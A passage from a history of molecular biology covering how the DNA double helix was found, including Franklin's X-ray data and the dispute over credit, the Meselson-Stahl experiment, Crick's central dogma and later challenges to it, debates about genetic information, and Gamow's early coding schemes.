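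Chandra and Xu also found that the presence of star researchers explains about two-thirds of the institutional effect. That leaves only 17 to 20 per cent of the total variation for everything else about a place, including its money, workshops and management. This suggests that much of what makes a laboratory good is whom it has already hired, but the estimate is uncertain, because in their 2024 draft stars explained only 20 to 25 per cent of the institutional effect.

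By 1962 the LMB had many established stars. Sanger already had a Nobel Prize, and Crick, Perutz and Kendrew received theirs that December. But when the unit began in 1947, Perutz and Kendrew had no permanent posts, and when Crick arrived two years later he was 33 and had no doctorate. The Council could not have picked them for their records, so hiring established stars does not explain the early discoveries. Bragg and Mellanby may have been good judges of unproven people, or lucky. Chandra and Xu's figures cannot show which, because they measure output by citation-weighted papers in leading journals rather than by rare discoveries such as the first protein structure.

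## Model building and X-ray data in the search for the DNA structure

In the early 1950s researchers had DNA only as fibres, so nobody could calculate its structure from X-ray spots as Perutz and Kendrew later did for proteins. The biochemist Paul Doty described the alternative, model building, in *The DNA Story, Part III* (2004). A model builder takes the known lengths and angles of chemical bonds, works out which shapes a chain could form, and compares those shapes with the X-ray photographs.

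### Pauling's alpha helix

Linus Pauling showed how well model building could work. In *The Structure of Proteins* (1951), Pauling, Corey and Branson asked what shapes a protein chain could take if every amino acid in it had the same surroundings. Each step along the chain must then involve the same rotation and the same shift along an axis, which produces a helix.

Pauling's group added two rules. The group of atoms that joins one amino acid to the next must be flat, because the bond between its carbon and nitrogen is partly a double bond and resists twisting. Each nitrogen must also form a hydrogen bond, a weak attraction in which a hydrogen atom on one group points toward an oxygen or nitrogen atom on another. They set the distance from nitrogen to oxygen across this bond at 2.72 Å.

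Only five rotations satisfied these conditions: 165, 120, 108, 97.2 and 70.1 degrees. In the first three, the hydrogen did not point towards the oxygen it was supposed to bond with. The fourth is the alpha helix, which has 3.7 amino acids per turn (360/97.2), with each turn 5.4 Å long. The fifth, with 5.1 amino acids per turn, also met this requirement but proved unimportant in proteins. Chemical rules had reduced the possibilities to these two, but measurements were still needed to choose between them.

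In their unsuccessful attempt of 1950, Bragg, Kendrew and Perutz had considered a similar helix, with exactly four amino acids per turn, and rejected it because it did not fit their maps of haemoglobin and myoglobin. They examined in detail only helices with a whole number of amino acids per turn, and treated the distances between atoms as approximate. Pauling knew the distances precisely because his laboratory had spent years determining the crystal structures of amino acids and other small molecules. His models therefore also depended on X-ray measurements, but of simpler substances.

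### The three-chain models

James Watson, a biologist who had trained with Luria, arrived in Cambridge in October 1951, and he and Crick soon tried Pauling's method on DNA. A DNA chain has a backbone of alternating sugars and phosphates, with a base attached to each sugar. Watson and Crick wound three backbones together in the middle and pointed the bases outwards.

Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin of King's College London quickly refuted Watson and Crick's model. The phosphates carry negative charges and repel one another, so Watson and Crick had relied on metal ions to hold them together. In his memoir *The Double Helix* (1968), Watson recalled Franklin's objection that water would surround the ions and prevent them from binding the phosphates. He had also misremembered the water content from a talk she had given, and DNA held at least ten times as much water as the model allowed.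 Bragg and John Randall, the head of the King's unit, agreed that Cambridge should leave DNA to King's.

Pauling and his colleague Robert Corey made much the same mistake in early 1953. They too proposed three chains with the phosphates at the centre. According to Arizona State University's summary of their paper, they acknowledged that they had not fully analysed the X-ray evidence. In *Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids*, Watson and Crick (1953) rejected the model because some atoms were too close together. More seriously, the fibres in the photographs were a salt of DNA, in which the phosphates have lost their acidic hydrogens, so nothing obvious would hold the charged phosphates together.

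Pauling's method worked less well for DNA partly because the DNA backbone is more flexible. In a protein, the flat peptide group leaves only two backbone bonds per amino acid that can rotate freely. Each link of a DNA backbone has six, so many more shapes are possible and a model builder needs more measurements to choose among them. Pauling had only older photographs, taken before anyone knew that DNA fibres come in two forms.

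### What the photographs fixed

Wilkins got unusually good DNA from the Swiss chemist Rudolf Signer in 1950. At a meeting in July 1951, he and Alec Stokes reported that the molecule was probably a helix about 20 Å wide. Randall had written to Franklin, without telling Wilkins, that Wilkins was giving up DNA and that she would take over. After the meeting she told Wilkins to stop working on DNA, and from then on they worked separately.

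Franklin, a physical chemist with long experience of X-ray work, found that DNA changes form with humidity. The drier A form is crystalline and gives a diffraction pattern with many sharp spots. In moist air the fibre takes up water, lengthens considerably and becomes the B form, which gives a simpler, blurrier pattern. Water moves in and out easily, so the phosphates, which attract it, are probably on the outside. In an early text reprinted by Speaking While Female, Franklin proposed a helix of two, three or four chains with the phosphates near the outside.

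Franklin concentrated on the A form because it promised more detail. By mid-1952 its X-ray pattern had persuaded her that it was not helical, and she jokingly announced the helix's death. Wilkins accepted her judgement and later regretted it. In a letter quoted in Live Science's *'Lost' Letters Reveal Twists in Discovery of Double Helix*, he complained that she had had the data for nine months and "wouldn't fit a helix to it".

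The B form gave much clearer evidence of a helix. Seen from the side, a helix is a zigzag, with one set of parallel strokes slanting left and another slanting right. Each set scatters X-rays at right angles to its strokes, so the photograph shows a cross. Crick, William Cochran and Vladimir Vand published the full theory in 1952, and Stokes worked it out independently. For a continuous helix, the marks lie on horizontal lines whose spacing depends on the length of one turn, and the intensity along line *n* is proportional to

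[*J*ₙ(2π*rR*)]²

where *r* is the radius of the helix and *R* measures the distance from the vertical centre line of the photograph. *J*ₙ is a Bessel function, a kind of wave whose first peak moves outwards as *n* increases. The first peaks on successive lines therefore form the arms of the cross.

In the X-ray pattern of the B form of DNA, the spacing of the lines indicated a repeat of 34 Å, and a strong mark on the tenth line showed that the bases were stacked 3.4 Å apart. If 34 Å is one full turn, each turn has ten bases, and each base is rotated 36 degrees from the last.

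The fourth layer line was missing from the X-ray pattern, which was a clue to the number of chains. If two similar chains share an axis and one is shifted along it by a fraction *f* of a turn, the intensity on line *n* is multiplied by a factor proportional to cos²(π*nf*). For *f* = 3/8, this factor is zero on the fourth line. Two evenly spaced chains, with *f* = 1/2, would have removed every odd-numbered line. Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling proposed the 3/8 shift when they published their photographs in April 1953.

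The A form showed that the chains of DNA run in opposite directions. Franklin found that its crystals have C2 symmetry, so a half turn about certain axes perpendicular to the fibre leaves the crystal unchanged. This turn reverses the direction of each chain, so every upward chain must have a downward partner. The partner must be in the same molecule because the repeating unit is too small for it to belong to a neighbouring one. Franklin had not seen this implication, but Crick did because he had worked on horse haemoglobin, whose crystals have the same symmetry.

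### Fitting the bases together

If two chains have their backbones on the outside, their bases must face each other. Adenine and guanine, which have two rings of atoms, are larger than thymine and cytosine, which have one. Since the order of bases along a chain can vary, it was hard to see how they could fit inside a regular helix. According to *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA*, chemists at Nottingham, including Michael Creeth, had already found that hydrogen bonds connect the bases, and Creeth had proposed a two-chain model in 1948.

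Chargaff had found that DNA always contains nearly equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and nearly equal amounts of guanine and cytosine. Human DNA, for instance, has about 30 per cent each of adenine and thymine and 20 per cent each of guanine and cytosine. These ratios suggest that the bases occur in pairs, but they do not show how the bases in a pair fit together, or even that they touch.

Watson tried to fit cardboard shapes of the bases together, at first using the wrong chemical forms. Textbooks commonly showed guanine and thymine with a hydrogen attached to an oxygen, the enol form. Jerry Donohue, an American chemist who had worked on small crystal structures with Pauling's group, told him that the hydrogen is normally on a nearby nitrogen, the keto form. A hydrogen bond needs a hydrogen on one side and an atom that attracts it on the other, so moving the hydrogen changes which bases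 can bond.

With the keto forms, adenine fitted thymine and guanine fitted cytosine. Each pair has one large base and one small, and the two pairs have almost the same shape, so either can go anywhere in the helix without making it bulge. In an interview from about 1990, which the interviewer posted as a comment on Why Evolution Is True's *Cobb and Comfort on Rosalind Franklin's contributions* (2023), Crick recalled that Watson found the pairs one morning before Crick came in. Crick then saw that either pair could be flipped over and still join the backbones in the same way, as chains running in opposite directions require.

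By 7 March 1953 they had a complete model. The main features came from different mixtures of measurement and building:

| Feature of the model | Evidence from measurements | Role of model building |
|---|---|---|
| Helix with ten bases per turn | The cross, and spacings of 3.4 and 34 Å, in the B form | Showed that a chain could take this shape |
| Phosphates on the outside | The way fibres take up water | Models with phosphates inside had failed |
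| Two chains | The missing fourth line, and the size and density of the repeating unit | Two chains left the right amount of room for paired bases |
| Chains in opposite directions | C2 symmetry of the A form | Showed that both chains could have the same shape |
| Right-handed helix | None, since mirror-image helices give the same fibre pattern | Left-handed versions seemed to force atoms too close together |
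| Adenine with thymine, guanine with cytosine | Chargaff's ratios | Supplied the actual fit, using the keto forms |

The base pairs explain how DNA can carry and copy information, and no X-ray photograph had revealed them. But Watson and Crick would have had little chance of finding them without the X-ray measurements they used to place the backbones. Their 1953 model also contained a small error, giving each pair two hydrogen bonds, whereas guanine and cytosine form three.

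### How the King's data reached Cambridge

In January 1953 Gosling gave Wilkins a particularly clear photograph of the B form, later famous as Photograph 51, which Gosling had taken under Franklin's supervision. A few days later Wilkins showed it to Watson, who saw that it was strong evidence for a helix and sketched it for Crick. In mid-February, by Doty's account, Perutz gave Crick a report on the work at King's. Perutz had received it as a member of a Medical Research Council committee that inspected the King's unit. The report included Franklin's measurements of DNA's repeating unit and its symmetry.

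The report was much more useful than the photograph because it gave exact figures. Watson could learn little from a brief look at the photograph beyond the helix he already expected. In later lecture notes, Crick credited the report with giving the dimensions of the repeating unit. Yet in the 1953 paper, Watson and Crick thanked Wilkins and Franklin only for knowledge of the "general nature" of their results, and said they did not know the details when they devised the structure. This claim is hard to reconcile with Crick's notes. The National Library of Medicine, in its commentary on the paper, concludes that Watson and Crick did not fully disclose how much they owed to Franklin.

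In 2023 Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort, who were writing biographies of Crick and Watson, argued that Franklin was an equal contributor and not a victim. Cobb described their evidence on the website Why Evolution Is True. In a letter to Crick, a doctoral student at King's implied that Franklin knew Perutz had her results and did not mind if Crick asked him about them. An unpublished 1953 article for *Time* magazine presented the structure as the joint work of the two laboratories. At a Royal Society exhibition that June, Franklin presented it as the work of all seven authors whose three papers had appeared together in April. Cobb said they had found no evidence that she felt robbed, but had not exonerated Watson and Crick.

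The letter weakens the claim of theft, but it is second-hand evidence of what Franklin thought. Even if she expected Perutz to discuss the report, she may not have agreed to let others build a model from it before she published. The exhibition took place after the papers had appeared, so it shows how she treated the result but doesn't establish what she had known in February.

The medical historian Howard Markel is harsher. IFLScience's *The True Story of Rosalind Franklin Is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes him as saying that Watson and Crick "absolutely would not" have found the structure without her data, and that a long campaign hid the data's importance. Watson and Crick apparently thought that she would have solved it herself in a few weeks. That seems optimistic, because her notebooks show that she had come to accept a helix of one or two chains but had not worked out that the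 chains run in opposite directions or how the bases pair. Doty also doubts that anyone could have finished without building models. Franklin died in 1958, four years before Watson, Crick and Wilkins received the Nobel Prize.

### Was the model right?

Delbrück recalled in his interview with Harding that some chemists at a Cold Spring Harbor meeting in 1953 doubted that anyone could ever prove the structure. He found it convincing and had written to Bohr comparing its discovery to that of the atomic nucleus. By 1978 researchers had established beyond doubt that most DNA has two strands, that these run in opposite directions and that their bases pair, but they still had not proved that the strands wind around each other. Donohue was among those who proposed alternatives, according to the National Library of Medicine.

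Delbrück expected chemists to settle the matter soon by making short pieces of DNA that would form true crystals. Crystallographers settled it in this way in 1980, 27 years after the model appeared, by solving the structure of a double helix of 12 base pairs without first guessing its shape.

Biologists accepted the double helix largely because it suggested how genes are copied. In *Genetical Implications of the Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid* (1953), Watson and Crick proposed that the two strands separate and each serves as a pattern for a new partner. This claim was separate from the structure itself, and biologists could test it.

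### Delbrück's objection

Delbrück accepted the structure but doubted that the strands could separate. The strands wind around each other once every ten bases, so they must unwind one turn for every ten bases copied. The DNA of phage T4 has about 17,000 turns, and an infected cell makes many copies of it within half an hour.

In *On the Replication of Desoxyribonucleic Acid (DNA)* (1954), as summarized in the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Delbrück considered how the strands might separate. They could slide past each other lengthwise or untwist completely, but he thought both processes too inelegant. He also rejected the idea that one strand could break at each turn, let the other through and rejoin, because this would spoil the symmetry that keeps the molecule stable. If both strands broke and exchanged ends, the pieces would face the wrong way, because the strands run in opposite directions.

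He proposed instead that breaking and copying happen together. As copying reaches each crossing, the old strands break and join onto the new ones, which run in the right direction. Every strand would then consist of alternating old and new pieces. If experimenters could label the old DNA, they could find out whether it stayed in whole strands or became scattered through all the copies.

### Meselson and Stahl's bands

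Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl carried out such a test at Caltech. In *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli* (1958), they described growing bacteria for 14 generations on nitrogen-15, which is heavier than ordinary nitrogen-14, so that almost all the nitrogen in the bacteria's DNA was heavy. They then added a tenfold excess of ordinary nitrogen and took samples as the bacteria continued to divide.

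They broke the cells open with detergent, added the contents to a solution of caesium chloride, and spun it at 44,770 revolutions per minute for 20 hours. Spinning makes the solution denser towards the outer end of the tube. DNA collects in a narrow band where the solution matches its density, and the band absorbs ultraviolet light and shows up in a photograph. The heavy DNA was less than 1 per cent denser than ordinary DNA, but this was enough to give two separate bands.

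The possible ways of copying predict different bands:

| Generations after the change | Old double helix stays whole | Each old strand stays whole | Old strands break into scattered pieces | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half heavy, half light | all half-heavy | all half-heavy | all half-heavy |
| 2 | a quarter heavy, three-quarters light | half half-heavy, half light | all a quarter heavy | half half-heavy, half light |

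The results from the first generation ruled out a double helix that stays whole during replication, and those from the second were consistent with Watson and Crick's proposal. The middle band lay halfway between the heavy and light bands, to within 2 per cent.

Meselson and Stahl then heated the half-heavy DNA to 100 °C for half an hour. It separated into two equal components, one heavy and one light, each with about half the original molecular weight. Under Delbrück's proposal, each strand would have contained both old and new material, so heating could not have separated the DNA into heavy and light strands. Delbrück submitted their paper to the journal.

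Meselson and Stahl still wrote of "subunits" and did not claim that these were single strands. Doty and a colleague had reported that salmon DNA kept its full molecular weight when heated, and Meselson and Stahl found the same. This seemed to mean that either the salmon's strands held together more tightly or the bacterial DNA was more complicated than a double helix. Later work showed that salmon DNA also separates into single strands.

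The experiment showed that the strands separate but not how they untwist. In 1978 Delbrück still considered that problem not fully solved, although biochemists had by then found enzymes that cut and reseal DNA. Some cut one strand, release the twist and close the gap, which is close to one of the possibilities he had rejected in 1954.

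## Crick's framework and the language of information

The double helix suggested how a cell copies a sequence of bases, but not what the sequence does. Francis Crick offered an answer in a lecture at University College London on 19 September 1957. He had no new experiments to report. *On Protein Synthesis*, the version published in 1958, proposed three ideas about how genes direct the making of proteins: the sequence hypothesis, the adaptor hypothesis and the central dogma.

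### Simplifying the problem

The biochemist Alexander Dounce had faced an old puzzle in his doctoral examination, which was how cells make proteins without needing an endless series of other proteins to make them. He concluded that cells must use templates. The bond between neighbouring amino acids is always the same, so a few enzymes could join any sequence if a template put the amino acids in order.

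Crick simplified the problem further. Textbooks listed every amino acid that chemists had found in any protein, but he and Watson reduced the list to a standard twenty. They assumed that cells make the others, such as the hydroxyproline in collagen, by altering a finished chain. Crick also set aside the question of folding, although a protein's activity depends on its shape. He thought the order of the amino acids probably determines how the chain folds, but he ignored folding mainly because biochemists could work out sequences and had no good way to study folds. *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology* (Crick, 1970) describes this as temporarily reducing a three-dimensional problem to one dimension.

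Making a protein involves a flow of energy and a flow of matter. Crick added a flow of information, and by "information" he meant only the specification of the protein's amino acid sequence.

### The sequence hypothesis

According to the sequence hypothesis, the order of the bases in a piece of nucleic acid alone determines its specificity and is "a (simple) code for the amino acid sequence of a particular protein".

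The best evidence that genes affect amino acid sequences came from sickle-cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease. Vernon Ingram, the chemist who had prepared haemoglobin with mercury for Perutz, found that patients' haemoglobin has valine at one position where normal haemoglobin has glutamic acid. This seemed to be the only difference among the roughly 300 amino acids in each half of the molecule.

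Tobacco mosaic virus provided the best evidence that nucleic acid determines the protein. Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat separated the virus into RNA and protein, then combined the RNA of one strain with the protein of another. Plants infected with this hybrid produced virus very similar to the strain that had supplied the RNA, with no appreciable copying of the other strain's protein. If the RNA came from a strain whose protein lacked the amino acid histidine, the new virus's protein lacked it too.

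The case for DNA was weaker. Crick cited Hershey's phage experiments, one example of transforming DNA that controlled an enzyme, and Benzer's linear map of a gene, which made sense if positions along the gene correspond to positions along a protein. But nobody had matched any group of bases to an amino acid, and Crick called the direct evidence for both the sequence hypothesis and the central dogma "negligible".

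### The adaptor hypothesis

Crick supposed that DNA in the nucleus directs the making of RNA, which then serves as the template for protein. Nobody had managed to design a template in which the RNA forms twenty kinds of cavity, each shaped to hold one amino acid. The bases mostly offer places for hydrogen bonds, but the side chains of amino acids such as leucine and valine cannot form these bonds and differ only in size and shape.

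Crick therefore proposed that small adaptor molecules carry amino acids to the template, so that the amino acids never touch it themselves. In his scheme, a special enzyme recognises each amino acid and attaches it to an adaptor, which probably contains a few bases. These pair with matching bases on the template, positioning the amino acid to join the chain. In the simplest version, a cell needs twenty adaptors and twenty enzymes. *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology* (Cobb, 2017) traces the idea to a note that Crick circulated in 1955 among the RNA Tie Club, an informal group led by the physicist George Gamow.

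The biochemists Mahlon Hoagland, Mary Stephenson and Paul Zamecnik had meanwhile found that amino acids attach to small RNA molecules in the cell fluid before they enter proteins. These molecules, now called transfer RNA, were the adaptors. Crick knew of the discovery but thought the molecules were too big to be adaptors. He argued that a piece of RNA even 25 bases long would take too long to find its place on the template, and suggested that the cell broke the molecules into pieces of about three bases. Transfer RNA has about 80 bases, but only three of them pair with the template. Cobb counts the adaptor as a successful prediction, which is fair for its function but not its size.

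Crick also chose the wrong RNA as the template. He proposed that it was a permanent part of the particles now called ribosomes, so that each particle would make its own kind of protein. In 1960 researchers realised that ribosomes can make any protein, and that a separate, short-lived messenger RNA brings them the sequence.

### The central dogma

Crick's central dogma states that "once 'information' has passed into protein it cannot get out again". Information here means the precise order of bases or amino acids. It may pass from one nucleic acid to another or from nucleic acid to protein, but not from protein to protein or from protein back to nucleic acid.

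Crick later explained that cells need complicated machinery to translate bases into amino acids, and that this machinery was unlikely to work backwards. A cell would therefore need separate machinery for reverse translation, and biologists had seen no trace of it. The dogma also implies that changes in an organism's proteins during its life cannot rewrite its genes, although Crick did not mention this in the lecture.

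The name "central dogma" was unfortunate, because a dogma is a belief that its followers may not question, but Crick wanted a word for a speculative idea. Jacques Monod had to explain the difference to him. Asimov Press' *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood* reports that Crick picked up the word from the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who used it to provoke people into testing the idea.

Students often learn the central dogma as "DNA makes RNA makes protein", a version Watson popularised in his 1965 textbook, though others had suggested similar formulas before Crick's lecture. Watson's version describes the usual route from gene to protein, while Crick's rules out certain other routes. A cell that made protein directly from DNA would be an exception to Watson's version but not to Crick's. In 2003, Crick wrote to the biologist Phillip Sharp suggesting the title "Watson's Dogma" for Sharp's planned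 talk on exceptions to the central dogma.

### Reverse transcriptase

In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore announced that certain tumour viruses have an enzyme, reverse transcriptase, that makes DNA from an RNA template. *Nature* published an editorial headed "Central dogma reversed". Crick replied by classifying all nine possible transfers of sequence among DNA, RNA and protein. He called a transfer general if it can occur in all cells, apart from minor exceptions, and special if it occurs only in unusual circumstances. He called the remaining three, which the dogma forbids, unknown.

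| Transfer | Crick's view in 1958, as he recalled it | His class in 1970 | Evidence in 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA to DNA | probable | general | cells copy their genes |
| DNA to RNA | probable | general | cells make RNA from genes |
| RNA to protein | probable | general | cells make proteins |
| RNA to RNA | probable | special | cells infected with certain viruses |
| RNA to DNA | possible | special | cells infected with certain viruses |
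| DNA to protein | possible | special | a test-tube system containing the antibiotic neomycin |
| Protein to protein | ruled out | unknown | none |
| Protein to RNA | ruled out | unknown | none |
| Protein to DNA | ruled out | unknown | none |

Reverse transcriptase contradicted Watson's one-way scheme but not Crick's claim, so Crick did not have to revise the dogma to save it. His 1958 text had allowed transfers between nucleic acids without excluding RNA to DNA. Crick's *Ideas on protein synthesis (Oct. 1956)*, an unpublished two-sheet typescript, had likewise defined the dogma by what it ruled out, and Cobb reports that its diagram included RNA to DNA as a possibility.

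### Prions and a new bacterial enzyme

In 1970 Crick named scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, as a possible exception to the central dogma because its infectious agent seemed to be a protein. In 1982 the neurologist Stanley Prusiner named such agents prions. If a prion could direct a cell to build new proteins with the prion's amino acid sequence, it would refute the dogma. Later research showed that prions instead make existing proteins of the same kind misfold in the same way, so the sequence of each protein still comes from its gene.

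Crick's definition of information leaves out shape, which arguably protects the central dogma from the awkward case of prions. The dogma can still be refuted, because a cell that copied a protein's sequence would be a clear exception. Prions are a bigger problem for Crick's assumption that a protein's sequence determines how it folds, because they show that one sequence can take two lasting shapes.

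A harder case is DRT3, a system that bacteria use against phages, which Wang, Yoneyama and colleagues studied in *Coordinated RNA- and protein-templated synthesis of double-stranded DNA* (2026). One of its enzymes builds a DNA strand of alternating cytosine and adenine without a nucleic acid template. Two amino acids near the enzyme's active site, a glutamic acid and an arginine, control which base can enter next.

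Leading researchers on the system disagree about what this means. ScienceAlert's *Scientists Discover a Bizarre New Way Life Can Make DNA... Without DNA* quotes Samuel Sternberg, a senior member of Wang's team, as saying that information in the protein is being "translated into a DNA sequence". Alex Gao, whose group at Stanford had published a study of DRT3 in April, said that the central dogma still holds, according to Shaastra's *DNA shows new way*. *Protein-directed nucleotide selection in the DRT3 defense system* (Niazi, 2026) agrees with Gao and compares the enzyme to one that cuts DNA at particular places. That second enzyme's structure determines where it cuts, but nobody would call the cutting site a translation of its amino acids.

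The results with altered enzymes favour Gao and Niazi. If the enzyme translated its amino acids into bases, changing an amino acid should change the DNA correspondingly. When Wang's team replaced either of the two amino acids, the enzyme usually lost almost all its activity. With one chemically similar substitute, it still made some of the same repeat. Crick's 1970 wording, which refers to "residue-by-residue" transfer, clearly excludes this case. Sternberg has a better argument under the looser 1958 wording, because a protein does determine the order of bases here, even if only as a repeated pair.

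### Questions the framework opened and set aside

Crick's framework let researchers ask which bases specify which amino acid, which RNA serves as the template, and what the adaptors are, without first knowing how proteins fold. Crick also predicted "protein taxonomy", in which biologists would trace evolution by comparing the sequences of the same protein in different species. Sanger's group had sequenced insulin from five species, and only the pig and whale sequences were identical. Crick expected the main features of protein synthesis to be known within ten years, and biochemists completed the table of the genetic code in nine.

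How much the lecture itself contributed is less clear. Crick said that the sequence hypothesis was already widely held. Cobb finds that only one other paper in the symposium volume mentioned Crick's new ideas, and that the pioneers of sequence comparison in the early 1960s did not cite him. The lecture probably did more to clarify what a small circle already assumed than to change other people's research immediately.

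The framework explained little about development. A nerve cell and a liver cell have essentially the same genes but use different ones, so an account of how genes specify proteins does not explain why the cells differ. Crick pointed out in 1970 that the central dogma does not cover how cells control the rate of these processes. But he hoped his principles would apply more widely, and the National Library of Medicine describes a letter in which he applied them to embryology, antibodies and the nervous system.

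Noble, Noble and Bourret, in *We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed*, argue that the central dogma has misled biologists for 60 years into treating genes as the controllers of life instead of its tools. Much of their criticism applies to Watson's version of the dogma, the one-way scheme from DNA to protein, which they attribute to Crick. Their case about research priorities is stronger, because sequences were much easier to study than the behaviour of whole cells, and success with sequences could draw attention away from cells.

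### Information, feedback and programs

Biology took the words "information" and "program" from sciences that developed around wartime and postwar engineering. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published a theory in 1948 for measuring how much information a message carries. His 1940 doctoral thesis was on genetics, but *Information Theory, Living Systems, and Communication Engineering* notes that he never published it and it attracted no attention. Also in 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its main idea was feedback, as when a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. John von Neumann supplied the comparison between an organism and a machine that follows stored instructions. All three took part in the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, which Rocha lists among the origins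 of the new field.

Watson and Crick's second paper of 1953 called the sequence of bases "the code which carries the genetical information". *Genetical information 60 years old today* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) asks whether they had read Shannon or Wiener, or had merely heard the terms in Cambridge. Watson had at least encountered the vocabulary, since a few weeks earlier he had signed a tongue-in-cheek letter to *Nature* that proposed the term "interbacterial information" and mentioned cybernetics. The word "code" could have come from Schrödinger, who had written of a code-script in 1944.

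Jacob and Monod crossed mutant bacteria to discover how a bacterium stops making an enzyme it does not need. Feedback was a useful way to describe this mechanism, but *code and matter* gives Wiener too much credit when it describes their account of gene regulation as taken directly from his ideas about feedback.

### Measuring life in bits

Shannon's unit is the bit, the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. If symbols occur with probabilities *p*, the average information per symbol is

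*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A symbol chosen from *N* equally likely ones carries log₂ *N* bits of information. A base, which is one of four, therefore carries 2 bits, and an amino acid, which is one of twenty, carries about 4.3. A protein of 300 amino acids carries about 1,300 bits, and the 900 bases that specify it carry 1,800.

Henry Quastler, a physician who had become an expert on radiation, worked with the physicist Sydney Dancoff to apply this theory to living things. According to The Information Philosopher, contributors to a volume that Quastler edited in 1953 made the first estimates of the information in a protein, a bacterium and a human being. One of them, the chemist Henry Linschitz, began with a crystal whose molecules can each point in either of two directions. Describing the directions of *N* molecules takes *N* bits, and if the directions are random, the crystal has an extra entropy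 of *Nk* ln 2. Measurements on frozen carbon monoxide had found about this much.

The method worked for the crystal because a physicist could list the possibilities and check the answer with a calorimeter. Nobody had a similar list for an organism. An estimate that includes the position of every molecule in a cell is far larger than one that includes only the order of its bases, and Shannon's theory gives no reason to prefer either. The number of bits also does not show what a sequence does. Normal and sickle-cell haemoglobin are equally long, so by this measure they contain the same amount of information, although one causes a fatal disease. Quastler warned that information in Shannon's sense "has nothing to do with meaning".

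Other contributors to Quastler's volume looked for signs that one amino acid influences which comes next, but they had little to measure because biochemists had worked out hardly any sequences. The physicist Hubert Yockey organised another symposium on information theory in biology later in the 1950s, which *Bacteria as computers making computers* calls successful but soon forgotten. Shannon's measure became more useful from the 1970s on as a statistical tool for analysing real sequences.

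### Is genetic information a metaphor?

The historian Lily Kay thought this failure revealed a weakness in the whole vocabulary of information. In *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (1995), she argued that nothing in the double helix required biologists to use it. They began to do so in the 1940s, when most still believed that genes were protein, and borrowed the language from cybernetics, computing and other fields with close military ties. She thought it lasted because it suited Cold War culture, not because it worked as science.

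Solomon Golomb, a mathematician who had worked on coding problems with Delbrück, rejected this in a 2001 review of Kay's later book of the same title for American Scientist. He wrote that no theorem of Shannon's or Wiener's had ever played a role in molecular biology, and that better biochemical techniques had driven its progress. He argued that the work he and his colleagues did on codes had needed no information theory, and that the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler could have done it. He also noted that scholars had talked of deciphering Egyptian hieroglyphs long before the Cold War.

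Golomb and Kay agree that biologists made little use of Shannon's mathematics. But Kay was wrong to conclude that the idea of information had no scientific use. Crick used "information" to mean the specification of a sequence, which let him list nine possible transfers among DNA, RNA and protein and predict that three would never occur. He could have made the same prediction using another word, such as "specificity".

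The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith defended a stronger notion of information in *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000). A dark cloud is a sign that it may rain, but it does not have its shape in order to inform us, whereas a weather forecast has its form because of what it conveys. Maynard Smith thought genes were like the forecast, because natural selection has preserved their sequences for their effects. He also stressed that the genetic code is arbitrary, as words are. No chemical law ties a triplet of bases to its amino acid, and with a different set of adaptors the same triplet could specify a different amino acid.

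The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts that genes code for amino acid sequences but denies that they code for an organism's traits. Adaptors and ribosomes translate bases into amino acids by a fixed rule, and no comparable rule leads from a protein to the shape of a nose. Another philosopher, Paul Griffiths, objects that selection has also shaped other things parents pass on, such as chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Maynard Smith's argument would imply that these carry information too, so it would not give genes the special status he wanted for them.

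Godfrey-Smith's narrower position fits the successes of molecular biology better. A biochemist can use the genetic code to predict that changing one base in a haemoglobin gene will replace glutamic acid with valine. But to find out why red blood cells then bend into sickles, biochemists had to study how the altered proteins stick together.

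## Theoretical codes and the biochemical solution of the genetic code

Crick's sequence hypothesis stated that the order of bases specifies the order of amino acids, but it did not give the rule. During the 1950s a small group of theorists, many of them physicists, tried to deduce the rule from arithmetic and a few known protein sequences. There are four bases and twenty amino acids, so single bases could specify only four amino acids, and pairs only 4 × 4 = 16. Triplets give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possibilities, more than three times as many as needed. The theorists wanted a principle that would reduce 64 to exactly 20. They also had to explain how a cell divides an unbroken string of bases into the right groups.

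### Gamow's diamond code

George Gamow, a physicist known for his work on the Big Bang, submitted a model of protein synthesis for publication in October 1953. In *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*, Stegmann (2016) calls it the first such model based on the double helix. Gamow noticed that the bases in DNA are about as far apart as the amino acids in a protein chain (3.4 Å and 3.7 Å). He therefore supposed that proteins form directly on DNA, with each amino acid fitting into a hollow between the bases.

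Each hollow is a diamond with a base at each corner. The left and right corners are a base pair, the top corner is a base from the pair above, and the bottom corner is a base from the pair below. One base of a pair determines the other, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible diamonds. Gamow assumed that swapping left with right, or top with bottom, made no difference to which amino acid would fit. That leaves two kinds of pair across the middle and ten combinations of top and bottom (four with the same base twice and six with different bases), for a total of twenty distinct diamonds.

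Gamow's biochemistry was weak. Roth reports in *Deciphering the Genetic Code* that Gamow took a list of the 25 most common amino acids and kept the first 20. His mistakes prompted the correct list of twenty. Crick recalled in a 1963 article, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?*, that he and Watson drew it up in reply to a letter from Gamow. Watson also objected that cells make proteins outside the nucleus, away from the DNA, and Gamow accepted that RNA must be the template.

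Crick showed that the diamond code failed even as a code. Neighbouring diamonds share bases, so each amino acid restricts which others can stand beside it. At most one kind of amino acid could appear on both sides of a given amino acid, yet biochemists had found tyrosine between two serines and also between two leucines. Changing one base would also usually change two or three amino acids in a row, whereas the insulins of two species can differ in just one amino acid.

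By 1955 Gamow and the biochemist Martynas Yčas had devised a new non-overlapping code, in which the order of the bases within a triplet did not matter. Four of the possible combinations have three identical bases, twelve have two, and four have three different bases, which again makes twenty.

### The RNA Tie Club

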